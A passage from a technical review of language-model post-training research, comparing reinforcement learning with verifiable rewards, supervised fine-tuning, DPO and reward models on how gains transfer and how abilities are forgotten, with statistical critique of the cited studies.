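Their test with another starting checkpoint fits the explanation less well. When they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics, its pooled score outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points, a statistically significant gain. The knowledge average rose by 10 points, largely because a medical benchmark went from 20.1 to 53.5, while the average of six coding benchmarks fell by about 2. The first model showed the opposite pattern. Hu and colleagues call the two results consistent because the gap between trained and untrained subjects was about 5 points in both, but a model can have that gap and still improve in untrained subjects, as this one did.

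They also found that longer training on mathematics widened the gap. The score outside mathematics had fallen by 0.3 points after 100 steps, 0.9 after 600 and 1.5 after 1,200, while the gain in mathematics grew from 1.7 to 4.7. The decline is steady, but it is not much larger than the difference between two runs of about one epoch, apparently with the same recipe, which lost 1.8 and 0.9 points outside mathematics. Those runs scored 87.1 and 72.6 on MATH-500, so the scoring may have changed between them.

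### The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test

Hu and colleagues use the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel (CMH) test to decide which changes are significant. The test compares two groups on a yes-or-no outcome when the data fall into separate strata, such as patients grouped by hospital. Here the groups are the two models' answers, the outcome is whether an answer is correct, and each benchmark is a stratum. The test compares the models within each benchmark before combining the results, so it never compares an easy benchmark with a hard one.

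Suppose each model gives $n_t$ answers on benchmark $t$. The trained model gets $a_t$ right and the starting checkpoint gets $c_t$ right. The test summarises the effect as a common odds ratio:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_t a_t\,(n_t-c_t)/n_t}{\sum_t c_t\,(n_t-a_t)/n_t}.$$

The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. In the mathematics run, the odds ratio was 1.19 for mathematics and 0.93 for everything else, where 1 means no change. At these ratios, a score of 50% would become about 54% in mathematics and 48% elsewhere.

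If training had no effect, each model should get about half of the correct answers on every benchmark. Writing $m_t = a_t + c_t$ for the total number of correct answers, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{\Big(\sum_t (a_t - m_t/2)\Big)^2}{\sum_t \dfrac{m_t\,(2n_t-m_t)}{4\,(2n_t-1)}},$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. (Hu and colleagues print a different denominator, and this standard formula doesn't reproduce all their verdicts. By this formula, for example, the knowledge-trained model's gain in mathematics is not significant.)

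The CMH test isn't well suited to two models that answer the same questions, because it treats their answers as unrelated. In the earlier example, a model goes from 700 to 730 correct answers out of 1,000, with 80 answers changing from wrong to right and 50 from right to wrong. The CMH test gives $15^2/101.9 = 2.2$, which is not significant (p = 0.14). McNemar's test, which uses only the answers that changed, gives $(80-50)^2/130 = 6.9$, which is significant (p = 0.009). McNemar's test is the CMH test with each question as its own stratum, so Hu and colleagues could have fixed the problem by stratifying by question.

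Ignoring the pairing usually makes a test less likely to detect real changes, so some of the changes reported as insignificant may have been real. But the test also understates the uncertainty, because it counts the 16 runs of AIME as 480 independent answers and ignores the differences between benchmarks. After 200 steps of mathematics training, a loss of 0.47 points outside mathematics counted as significant while a gain of 2.07 points within it did not, because the benchmarks outside mathematics have far more questions. Having more questions makes it easier to detect a small change on those particular benchmarks, but a claim about unseen subjects depends on how much the effect varies from one benchmark to another. If we treat the 12 benchmarks outside mathematics as the sample, the main run's average change of +0.5 points has a 95% interval from −1.5 to +2.4.

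### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the RL models are compared with. The RL model of Huan and colleagues finished 24.2 points above the better SFT model on non-reasoning tasks, but only 7.6 of those points are improvement over the starting checkpoint, and the rest come from the SFT model's decline. Hu and colleagues had no SFT models to compare with, so even an RLVR run that preserved every ability would count in their study as a failure to transfer.

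The two studies also use different measures, one relative and the other pooled. If we take a plain average of the changes in points for both, the results no longer differ in sign. Outside mathematics, Huan and colleagues' RL model gained 14.2 points and Hu and colleagues' mathematics-trained model gained 0.5, which is still a large difference in size.

The starting checkpoints probably explain much of that gap. Qwen3-14B-Base was a pretrained model that still had to learn how to answer questions, while Hu and colleagues' model had already learned from DeepSeek R1's worked answers. On ACPBench, the planning benchmark, the pretrained model scored 10.7, and all three kinds of training raised the score by 55 to 59 points. Because the gain was similar for every method, it more likely came from answering in the right form than from better planning. CoQA, which began at 10.0, may have improved for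 a similar reason. The average gain on the other six benchmarks was 6.8 points.

Model size may also matter, since one model had 14 billion parameters and the other 1.5 billion. In the audit, one team's RL recipe changed the non-reasoning average by −0.1 points at 1.5B, +2.8 at 7B and +13.2 at 14B. Most of the 14B gain comes from HaluEval, and without that benchmark the gain is 2.9 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that gains transfer no better in larger models, but their comparison includes the Qwen2.5-Coder models with implausible starting scores, and in one family the larger model started from a different kind of checkpoint.

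The studies also chose different tasks. Huan and colleagues count programming as "other reasoning", where it supports their case for broad transfer. Hu and colleagues separate code from knowledge and find that the knowledge tasks lower the average. Both studies used LiveCodeBench, where mathematics training raised scores by 10.9 points in the 14B model and 2.8 points in the 1.5B model.

### When RLVR generalises better than SFT

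The starting model's ability also affects which method generalises better. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) generated questions about networks of ten variables that influence one another. Each question asks for one of three kinds of probability. To use a medical example, an association question asks how likely recovery is for patients seen taking a drug. An intervention question asks how likely recovery is if a doctor gives the drug. A counterfactual question asks how likely it is that a patient who took no drug and stayed ill would have recovered with it.

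They trained Qwen2.5 Instruct models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on one kind of question, then tested them on all three kinds. The test networks were always new. A program calculated the right probabilities, and an answer had to be almost exact to count as correct.

At 7B and 32B, RLVR beat SFT when the training and test questions were of different kinds, and also when both were association questions or both were intervention questions. SFT did better at 3B when the training and test questions were of the same kind, and at every size when both were counterfactual.

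The 3B model rarely got the right answer by working step by step, so that approach seldom earned a reward. After RLVR it usually skipped the working and guessed. None of the models examined used the right method for counterfactual questions, either before or after training, and explaining the method in the prompt hardly helped. The larger models sometimes reasoned correctly on the other two kinds of question, and RLVR led them to sum out variables a few at a time instead of all at once and to make fewer mistakes in deriving probabilities.

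In the main comparison, the SFT models answered directly, while the RLVR models reasoned first. On association and intervention questions, the 32B model did better when it reasoned without extra training than it did after SFT. A good part of RLVR's advantage therefore comes from reasoning before answering, which SFT can also teach when the example answers include reasoning. Lu and colleagues compared the methods with a paired permutation test, which suits models that answer the same questions. The test randomly swaps the two models' results on each question and counts how often this produces a difference as large as the one observed.

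*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a similar advantage for RL. The researchers trained models to find counterexamples that a program could check, first by SFT and then by RLVR. The gains on GSM8K, MATH, AIME and MMLU came with the RLVR stage. The result is an average over four training seeds, and the training data contained neither questions from these benchmarks nor practice in their answer formats. Most of the transfer is from one kind of mathematics to another.

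### Which problems improve

An average gain doesn't show whether different runs improve the same things. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) compared 18 post-training runs on competition mathematics. Eight started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model Hu and colleagues used, and ten from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Sixteen of the trained models were existing RL models from various groups. Duan trained the other two to match a stronger model's probabilities on answers they generated themselves.

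Duan looked at problems that the starting model solved in fewer than about one in ten attempts, and measured how much each run raised the chance of solving each one. To find out whether the runs agreed, Duan split them into two halves, averaged the gains within each half, and calculated the correlation $r$ between the halves across problems. A standard formula converts this into the reliability of the average over all runs:

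$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

The square root of $R$ is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation with the average gain that we can expect from any prediction made before training. A ceiling of 0.9 corresponds to $R = 0.81$ and a correlation of 0.68 between the halves.

Among runs from unrelated groups, the ceiling was 0.89 for the first starting model and 0.90 for the second. Independent runs therefore tend to improve the same problems. The pattern held for problems from 2025 and 2026, and on the first model a problem's similarity to public training data was almost unrelated to its gain. Single runs agreed much less closely. The shared pattern accounted for only 28% and 36% of the variation in one run's gains, and most of the rest was specific to that run.

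Part of the agreement could be an artefact, because every run's gain is measured against the same estimate of the starting model's ability. If that estimate is too low for a problem, all the runs appear to improve on that problem. Duan repeated the analysis with separate estimates for the two halves, and the ceilings fell only to 0.80 and 0.84.

The two starting models improved on largely different problems. On 152 problems that both could sometimes solve, the correlation between their average gains was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.42. Correcting for noise in the averages raises it to about 0.3. The length limit was about 32,000 tokens for one model and 3,000 for the other, which may also have lowered the correlation.

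Duan tested only mathematics, so the results don't show whether gains reach law or medicine. They do make the contrast between Hu and colleagues' Qwen and Llama models less surprising. If two models of the same size gain on different problems within one subject, we shouldn't expect one model's gains to predict which other subjects will improve in another model. An earlier run on the same starting checkpoint is a better guide. Duan found that one existing run predicted a new run's gains with a correlation of 0.52 for the first model and 0.34 for the second, compared with 0.36 and 0.17 for the best measure taken from the starting model alone.

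### What carries over

The best-supported form of the transfer claim is that training a capable pretrained model on mathematics with RLVR preserves its other abilities better than SFT on a teacher's solutions does. Two pairs of 14B models support this, though one pair was trained on several subjects. RLVR may preserve these abilities better because it trains the model on its own answers.

The evidence that mathematics training also improves programming is weaker. The training improved programming in the controlled runs on two Qwen models but lowered the Llama model's average coding score. In medicine, law, finance and conversation, whether scores rise or fall depends on the starting checkpoint and the benchmark. The large gains came mostly from models that started with very low scores, some too low to be a fair measure of what the model knew. A developer with a well-trained assistant can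 therefore expect RLVR on mathematics to improve its mathematics, but would need to test how it affects other abilities.

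## Preference rewards and verifiers compared under one recipe

RLHF usually trains a model on conversational requests and scores its answers with a reward model, whereas RLVR usually trains a model on mathematics or code and checks its answers with a verifier. If the RLHF model is better at conversation, the cause could be the prompts, the reward or the combination. Li's comparison of DPO with online methods avoided this ambiguity by using only GSM8K questions, so it gives no evidence about conversation.

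Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the prompts and the reward separately. In every run, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model, on 5,000 prompts using the same PPO settings. The mathematics prompts are competition problems from MATH's training split, and the web prompts are questions from many subjects, mostly science and engineering. Both sets have reference answers. The chat prompts are open-ended requests from UltraFeedback without reference answers.

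A rule-based verifier checked the mathematics answers. For web questions, a small language model compared the final answer with the reference. The reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored the whole response without a reference. Each run made 15 passes through its prompts, with responses of at most 3,072 tokens and no KL penalty.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval | Mean of seven | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
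| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting checkpoint | | 71.6 | 58.5 | 42.8 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 52.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 52.2 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 52.4 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 51.7 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Verifier | – | – | – | – | – |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 52.9 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

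The "mean of seven" is the macro-average of MATH-500, HumanEval, OlympiadBench, Minerva Math, AIME, GPQA and MBPP. Arena-Hard is a judged chat benchmark like AlpacaEval 2.

In mathematics, science and code, the five runs finished within 1.2 points of each other on average, about 10 points above the starting checkpoint. Training on chat with a reward model did as well as training on mathematics with a verifier. In conversation, the same two runs are 31.3 points apart on AlpacaEval 2. Going from one to the other through the run that used mathematics prompts with the reward model splits the gap in two:

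$$61.2-29.9 \;=\; \underbrace{(61.2-34.3)}_{\text{change of prompts: } 26.9} \;+\; \underbrace{(34.3-29.9)}_{\text{change of reward: } 4.4}.$$

By this route, 86% of the difference comes from the prompts. But the same change of reward adds 12.7 points on web prompts, so its effect depends on the prompts. This is probably because good answers to a competition problem differ little apart from the result, so a reward model has few other qualities to reward. The split could also differ if we changed the reward last, but checking this would require a run on chat prompts with a verifier, which the study doesn't have.

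### AIME, MBPP and GPQA

The two runs with equal averages differ on three benchmarks. On AIME, the run trained on mathematics with the verifier scored 14.3, and the run trained on chat with the reward model scored 11.7. Yin and colleagues conclude that a verifier still helps most on the hardest problems. They may be right, but when they repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, the chat run scored higher on AIME, by 15.7 to 13.5.

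The difference on MBPP is more consistent across models. Training on chat with the reward model gave a score of 56.4, against 61.1 for training on mathematics with the verifier. Chat training also trailed by 2.0 points on the 8B model and 5.0 on a Llama model. The chat run that ended at 56.4 had reached 61.1 after ten passes through the data, then fell over the last five. With a smaller, 4-billion-parameter reward model, the final score was 61.4, so the loss may come from the larger reward model in particular or from training too long against it.

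On GPQA, the chat run with the reward model scored 49.0, while the verifier run scored 43.4, the same as the starting checkpoint. However, GPQA has only 198 questions, and scores moved a lot during training. The web run with a verifier scored 53.5 after five passes and 38.9 after fifteen.

### Better reasoning or better-behaved answers

The gains could come from better reasoning or from presenting answers in a format the scorer accepts. Yin and colleagues used a language model and some manual checks to classify every wrong answer on MATH-500. The starting checkpoint made reasoning errors on 26.6% of problems and format errors on 1.8%. Training on mathematics with the verifier reduced these to 19.6% and 0.6%, and training on chat with the reward model reduced them to 20.0% and 0.8%. By this count, about 7 percentage points of each run's gain come from fewer reasoning errors and about 1 point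 from fewer format errors.

The "reasoning" category also includes answers that repeated a few characters, restated the problem or stopped unfinished. Yin and colleagues don't report how common these were on MATH-500. On Arena-Hard, the starting checkpoint hit the token limit in a quarter of its answers, compared with about 1 to 3% for the trained models. Some of the improvement in mathematics may therefore come from learning to finish answers within the limit.

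The gains also came quickly. After one pass through the chat prompts, the model had gained 5.6 of the eventual 7.6 points on MATH-500. This speed fits the elicitation view, in which training draws out ability that the pretrained model already has.

The coding gains are weaker evidence of transfer. After one pass over the mathematics prompts, the model trained with the verifier scored 7.3 on HumanEval and the one trained with the reward model scored 73.2, but both scored near 80 by the fifth pass. Yin and colleagues attribute the early scores mostly to how quickly each run learned the response format. The 8B starting checkpoint scored 32.9 on HumanEval, compared with 58.5 for the 4B model. On MBPP, the 8B checkpoint often wrote line breaks as visible characters, and correcting them raised its score from 9.8 to 43.1. Formatting errors that lower the starting score can inflate the gain from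 any training method.

The pass@k results add a little evidence that training improved reasoning. On the 2024, 2025 and 2026 AIME exams combined, training on chat with the reward model raised pass@1 from 7.7% to 11.7% and pass@32 from 33.3% to 36.7%. Training on mathematics with the verifier raised them to 14.3% and 38.9%. But the gains at pass@32 amount to three and five problems out of 90, and on the 2026 exam alone the starting checkpoint solved 11 problems when given 32 attempts at each, compared with 8 and 9 for the trained models.

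### Other models, reward models and judges

Yin and colleagues repeated several of the runs on a larger pretrained model and on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already learned to hold a conversation.

| Starting model | Training | Mean of seven | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | None | 38.3 | 14.2 | 45.6 |
| | Mathematics, verifier | 55.5 | 35.6 | 69.0 |
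| | Mathematics, reward model | 56.1 | 39.1 | 74.7 |
| | Chat, reward model | 55.9 | 63.6 | 85.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | None | 28.3 | 20.8 | 26.0 |
| | Mathematics, verifier | 31.8 | 23.3 | 27.2 |
| | Mathematics, reward model | 31.7 | 29.9 | 31.4 |
| | Chat, reward model | 31.2 | 35.1 | 45.9 |

The Llama results follow the same pattern. Averages in mathematics, science and code are similar, and training on chat prompts with a reward model leads by a wide margin in conversation. But training on mathematics with a verifier improved conversation much less on Llama, adding 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 21 to 26 on the pretrained Qwen models. The large Qwen gains therefore probably come from learning to answer a request properly at all, which the Llama model could already do.

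The Llama model also gained little in mathematics and code, about 3 points on average with any of these methods. More than a third of that gain came from GPQA, where the model started at 10.1%, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

The preference reward's lead in conversation held with smaller reward models and with a different judge. Two smaller reward models from the same family gave AlpacaEval 2 scores of 54.0 and 53.5, below the larger model's 61.2 but far above either verifier run. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the usual judge, the lead over the verifier run on mathematics shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 15.2 to 7.7 on Arena-Hard, but the order stayed the same. Adjusting Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting left a lead of 14.2 points.

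Nearly every row comes from a single training run. Yin and colleagues used two seeds in only one setting, where half the prompts were mathematics, half were chat, and the reward model scored every response. The two resulting models differed by 4.0 points on GPQA and by at most 2.1 on the other benchmarks. Two runs give a very imprecise estimate of seed variation. The models scored 52.5 and 54.0 on AlpacaEval 2, which gives a 95% interval for the standard deviation of 0.5 to 34 points.

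An unlucky seed is a poor explanation for the conversation gap, which is large and recurs in many settings. The claim that prompts and rewards hardly matter for mathematics and code is less certain, because single runs can't rule out a real difference of a few points in either direction.

### Correctness inside the reward model

Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may encode some correctness, so the equal scores in mathematics don't mean that a model can learn to reason without any signal of correctness. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced the reward models used here, supports this suggestion. In one of its tests, each reward model picked the best of $N$ answers to questions with known solutions. Accuracy rose with $N$ for nearly all of them, which would not happen if the scores measured only tone and style.

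Some of the chat prompts were related to the tests, with about 4% concerning mathematics and 24% technology and computing. A better interpretation of the result may be that a reward model trained on many preferences can replace a verifier on these benchmarks.

In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested how well a reward model made for mathematics can substitute for a verifier. They first compared the two on 750 answers to problems that are hard to check automatically. The best rule-based verifier accepted 68% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. The reward model, at its most lenient threshold, accepted 92% of the correct answers but also 46% of the wrong ones.

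They then trained a Qwen3-4B model, after a short SFT stage, on 2,000 mathematics problems. When the problems were easy to check, the average over four benchmarks rose from 48.2 to 58.3 with the verifier and to 56.4 with the reward model. When the answers came in awkward forms, the average rose to 55.1 with the reward model but fell slightly to 47.4 with the verifier. The type of reward can therefore matter a good deal in mathematics when the verifier fails to recognise correct answers.

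Their own method combines the two. Let $c$ be the verifier's verdict, 0 or 1, and let $u$ be the reward model's score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 among answers with the same verdict. With equal bands for right and wrong answers, the reward is

$$\hat r = c + \alpha\,(2u-1).$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.05, wrong answers score between −0.05 and 0.05 and correct ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so no wrong answer can outscore a correct one. When every answer in a group is wrong, a verifier alone gives GRPO nothing to learn from, but here the reward model still ranks those answers. The full method also gives more weight to prompts where the reward model's scores vary widely. It reached 62.0 on the easily checked problems and beat either reward used alone on a second, weaker model.

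### What judged conversation leaves out

When a model trained against a reward model gains a lot on AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard, part of the gain comes from the similarity between the training signal and the test. Yin and colleagues didn't test precise instruction following, safety or factual recall, and results on any of these could have changed the overall findings.

In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Nvidia trained 8B and 14B reasoning models against a 72B reward model, after removing mathematics and competitive-programming prompts. LiveCodeBench scores still rose by 9 to 11 points and AIME 2025 scores by 1 to 4, which supports the finding that chat training can help with code and mathematics. Arena-Hard scores rose by 16 to 20 points, but IFEval scores fell by 14 to 21. The developers suggest that the qualities people prefer can conflict with strict constraints.

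The same project suggests how a reward for chat can raise coding scores without teaching the model any programming. The models had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek R1, and the developers credit RLHF with making that reasoning less wordy and repetitive, so the models made better use of a limited number of tokens. If the reasoning never ended, the reward model usually gave the unfinished text a low score.

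### Conversation without a reward model

Yin and colleagues conclude that gains in open-ended conversation require a reward model. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) partly support this in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*. They find that reasoning learned through RLVR carries over poorly to open-ended tasks, but that using a reward model to train a model to reason before answering chat prompts added 3 to 7 points on three chat benchmarks. Neither result shows what would happen if a verifier could score chat data.

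Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, came close to testing this. They turned pairs of preferred and rejected answers into multiple-choice questions, and a program checked whether the model chose the preferred answer. On seven mostly open-ended benchmarks, a 14B reasoning model averaged 32.7 before training, 37.5 after ordinary training with a reward model and 40.8 after the multiple-choice training.

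However, those two runs used different prompts. With matched prompts, the advantage fell from 3.3 points to 1.75. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which doesn't reason before answering, the advantage was 0.5 points, and the reward model did better on AlpacaEval 2. The multiple-choice method also kept a small reward-model term, because answers became very short without it.

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) uses reference answers to calculate rewards for open-ended text. On two 3B Qwen models, this beat training with a reward model by 2.3 and 2.7 points. The claim that conversation requires a reward model is therefore too strong. But all the successful methods used information about what a good open-ended answer looks like, from a reward model, preference labels or references. A verifier that checks only a mathematical result does not provide that information.

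### Mixing the rewards

Developers can combine the two rewards. Yin and colleagues trained the 4B model in two separate runs on equal shares of mathematics and chat prompts. In one run the reward model scored everything, and in the other the verifier scored the mathematics half. The verifier seemed to help mathematics and hurt conversation. The run that used it scored higher on MATH-500 (81.0 against 78.6) and AIME (14.1 against 12.9) but lower on AlpacaEval 2 (46.5 against 54.0).

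The advantage in mathematics disappears if we use the other seed of the run with only the reward model, which scored 80.6 on MATH-500 and 14.4 on AIME. The AlpacaEval gap is still 6.0 points, but Arena-Hard was almost the same in all three runs. The mixed-reward run divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's scale, and a different divisor could have changed the balance between the two skills.

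### Applying one reward after the other

In the sequential runs, each stage used 5,000 prompts and started from the previous stage's final checkpoint.

| Order | MATH-500 | Mean of seven | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics with verifier, then chat | 83.2 | 54.5 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat, then mathematics with verifier | 80.4 | 52.1 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Web with verifier, then chat | 80.0 | 54.2 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
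| Chat, then web with verifier | 79.6 | 53.0 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

Starting with the verifier gave a higher average in mathematics, science and code, by 2.4 and 1.2 points. Starting with chat gave higher AlpacaEval 2 scores, but the Arena-Hard scores don't confirm that these models were better at conversation. Each row is again a single run. The two-stage models had twice as much training as the single-stage ones, so a score of 83.2 on MATH-500 doesn't show that training with two rewards is better than training longer with one.

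Training on mathematics after chat lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 61.2 to 52.2. Ettinger and colleagues report a similar fall for Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, which was trained at a much larger scale. Its reinforcement-learning stage, which followed DPO, raised AIME 2025 from 23.3 to 57.9 but lowered AlpacaEval 2 from 69.7 to 59.8, even though that stage included chat prompts scored by a language model.

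Nvidia's developers have changed the order of training stages from one model to the next. For *Nemotron-Cascade* they first tried mathematics and code before RLHF, then moved RLHF to the front because it gave a stronger and less wordy starting point for mathematics. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) starts with verifiable instruction following and puts RLHF later, since RLHF with the newer reward model hardly affected instruction-following scores. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also puts RLHF after RLVR. The training data and reward models changed between these projects too, so comparing them doesn't show which order is best in general, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* says that no single order suits every model.

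### Starting RLVR from SFT or from DPO

Ettinger and colleagues tested whether a DPO stage before RLVR is worth having. They ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on Olmo 3 Think 7B twice, once from the SFT checkpoint and once from the DPO checkpoint.

| Benchmark | SFT | SFT, DPO | SFT, RLVR | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Lead from starting at DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 77.9 | +0.5 |
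| BigBench-Hard | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 86.8 | +3.6 |
| GPQA | 45.8 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 50.2 | +7.5 |
| ZebraLogic | 57.9 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 62.9 | −0.2 |
| AGIEval English | 77.2 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 80.1 | +1.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 | +1.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 70.0 | 73.2 | +3.2 |
| HumanEval+ | 88.2 | 91.4 | 87.9 | 89.9 | +2.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 | +2.7 |
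| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 | −0.5 |
| Average | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 | +2.2 |

Starting RLVR from the DPO model rather than the SFT model gave a higher score on eight of the ten benchmarks. The SFT start scored higher on ZebraLogic and IFEval, by margins too small to matter, although Ettinger and colleagues write that it never overtook the DPO start. DPO alone also scored higher on average than RLVR alone. After DPO, RLVR raised IFEval by 6.4 points, 44% of its total gain, and lowered AIME 2024 and both coding scores by 1.4 to 1.7 points.

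According to its caption, the table reports single evaluation runs. GPQA accounts for a third of the lead, and without it the lead is 1.6 points. The GPQA score of 50.2 may be partly luck, because the released 7B model, which went through the same three stages, averaged only 46.2 over three evaluations. The experiment didn't include DPO after RLVR, so it supports adding a DPO stage but doesn't show that DPO has to come before RLVR.

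These preferences came from pairing a capable model with a weak one, rather than from human judgements of style. For each prompt, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. Fine-tuning an earlier SFT checkpoint on the preferred answers alone lowered its average from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the pairs raised the same checkpoint's average to 72.9.

Ettinger and colleagues think a DPO model is a better starting point for RLVR than an SFT model. On AIME, the DPO model had a higher pass@k than the SFT model for every $k$ up to 32, even though its outputs were less varied. When a model solves more problems in at least some of its attempts, the verifier has more correct answers to reward.

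## Abilities lost in training that an average can hide

A benchmark suite can find only the losses it tests for. If training damages 3 of a model's 30 abilities and a developer tests 10 of the 30 at random, the chance of missing all three is

$$\frac{20\times19\times18}{30\times29\times28}\approx 28\%.$$

Real benchmark suites may miss more lost abilities than randomly chosen ones would, because developers tend to test the skills they trained. Even when a suite covers a damaged ability, gains on other benchmarks can offset the loss in the average.

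*CapTrack* gives an example from legal training. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model trained on legal data scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.7% higher on IFEval. A developer who ran only these two tests would have seen no damage, but the model's scores on tests in other languages had fallen by 16.4%. (These are relative changes, not points.)

### Fifty-two measurements of one model

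*CapTrack* takes 52 measurements from 28 existing benchmarks and sorts them into three groups:

- what a model can do when prompted well, such as recalling facts, reasoning, and coping with reworded questions or other languages
- what it does by default, such as whether it answers or refuses, how much it covers and how long its answers are
- how reliably it carries out instructions, which includes keeping to a format, calling tools, remembering earlier turns and citing sources

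The researchers tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. They trained each for one epoch on general data mixed with either legal or medical data, using SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO.

SFT caused the largest losses. In the legal runs, the Llama models lost 29.4% on multilingual tests, 16.6% on keeping track of a conversation and 13.5% on following instructions, but only 4.3% on knowledge and basic skills. The Qwen models were generally more stable, though not on multilingual tests. Larger models did not consistently lose less than smaller ones.

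DPO lost 2.4% on average, compared with 12.7% for SFT. With the same amount and mix of data, learning rate and batch size as SFT, it still lost only 2.7% on average. Learning less doesn't explain DPO's smaller loss, at least in law, where it raised LegalBench scores by an average of 4.3% across the seven models, compared with 2.3% for SFT. On a medical test of causal claims, however, SFT improved all seven models and DPO made two of them worse.

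DPO still lowered multilingual scores by about 9% in the worst-affected models and made the Llama models 7.1% worse at refusing unsafe requests, as also happened in Tülu 3's DPO stage. When DPO followed SFT, it reversed some of the earlier damage. For example, the Llama models' loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%. The researchers caution that a recovered score could come from superficial changes such as padding rather than restored behaviour.

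Some of the changes counted as forgetting here may be harmless. Shorter answers and fewer emojis lower the score, although many lawyers would welcome both. The Gemma models' 54.9% fall after SFT was in how readily they responded to prompts from which the researchers had cut off the question, and not answering such a prompt may be reasonable. The averages for SFT and DPO are therefore a better measure of how much behaviour changed than of how much worse the models became.

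The study includes a small GRPO experiment on three models, in which average losses were about 4%. The reward came from a trained reward model rather than a verifier, so the study doesn't test RLVR.

### Why a model's own answers may protect it

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer an explanation of why models might forget less with reinforcement learning than with SFT. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using either SFT or GRPO without a KL penalty, then tested it on six older benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval. Because a high learning rate can make either method look destructive, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new task and keeping scores on the older benchmarks. Those older scores hardly changed as the model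 learned the new task with GRPO, but they fell with SFT, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

Their explanation is that many different models can solve the same task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the starting model $\pi_0$. Suppose $\pi_0$ answers a question wrongly 60% of the time and gives two equally correct answers, A and B, 30% and 10% of the time. If we throw away the wrong answers and keep the rest in proportion, we get A 75% of the time and B 25%. Of all the distributions that are always correct, this one has the smallest KL divergence from $\pi_0$. If $s$ is the starting model's chance of being correct, that smallest divergence is

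$$\min_{q\ \text{always correct}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_0) = -\log s,$$

which is 0.92 here. A teacher that always gives answer B would also be always correct, but its divergence is $-\log 0.1$, or 2.30. SFT pulls the model towards whatever its teacher writes, however unusual that is for the model. Reinforcement learning only reweights answers that the model already gives.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions that neural networks don't generally meet, policy-gradient training (the family of methods that includes GRPO) ends at the always-correct model closest to the starting model. They also tested which feature of reinforcement learning limits forgetting. On the chemistry task, a version that learned only from the model's correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO, which also learns from wrong ones. SimPO, which learns from good and bad answers written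 in advance, forgot about as much as SFT. The reduced forgetting therefore seems to come from training on the model's own current answers rather than from penalising mistakes.

### How well distance predicts forgetting

If this explanation is right, a developer could predict forgetting without testing any old ability, by measuring how far training has moved the model on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues report that the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, averaged over the new task's prompts, predicts forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96, which would mean it accounts for 96% of the variation in forgetting.

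The 0.96 comes from a three-layer network that classifies small images, not from a language model. The network first learned to recognise clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, and was then trained further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so many solutions were equally correct. The researchers could work out here which correct labels lay closest to the starting network. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which is good evidence that distance from the starting network matters more than the algorithm. Changes in the network's weights predicted forgetting much less well, with an $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.58.

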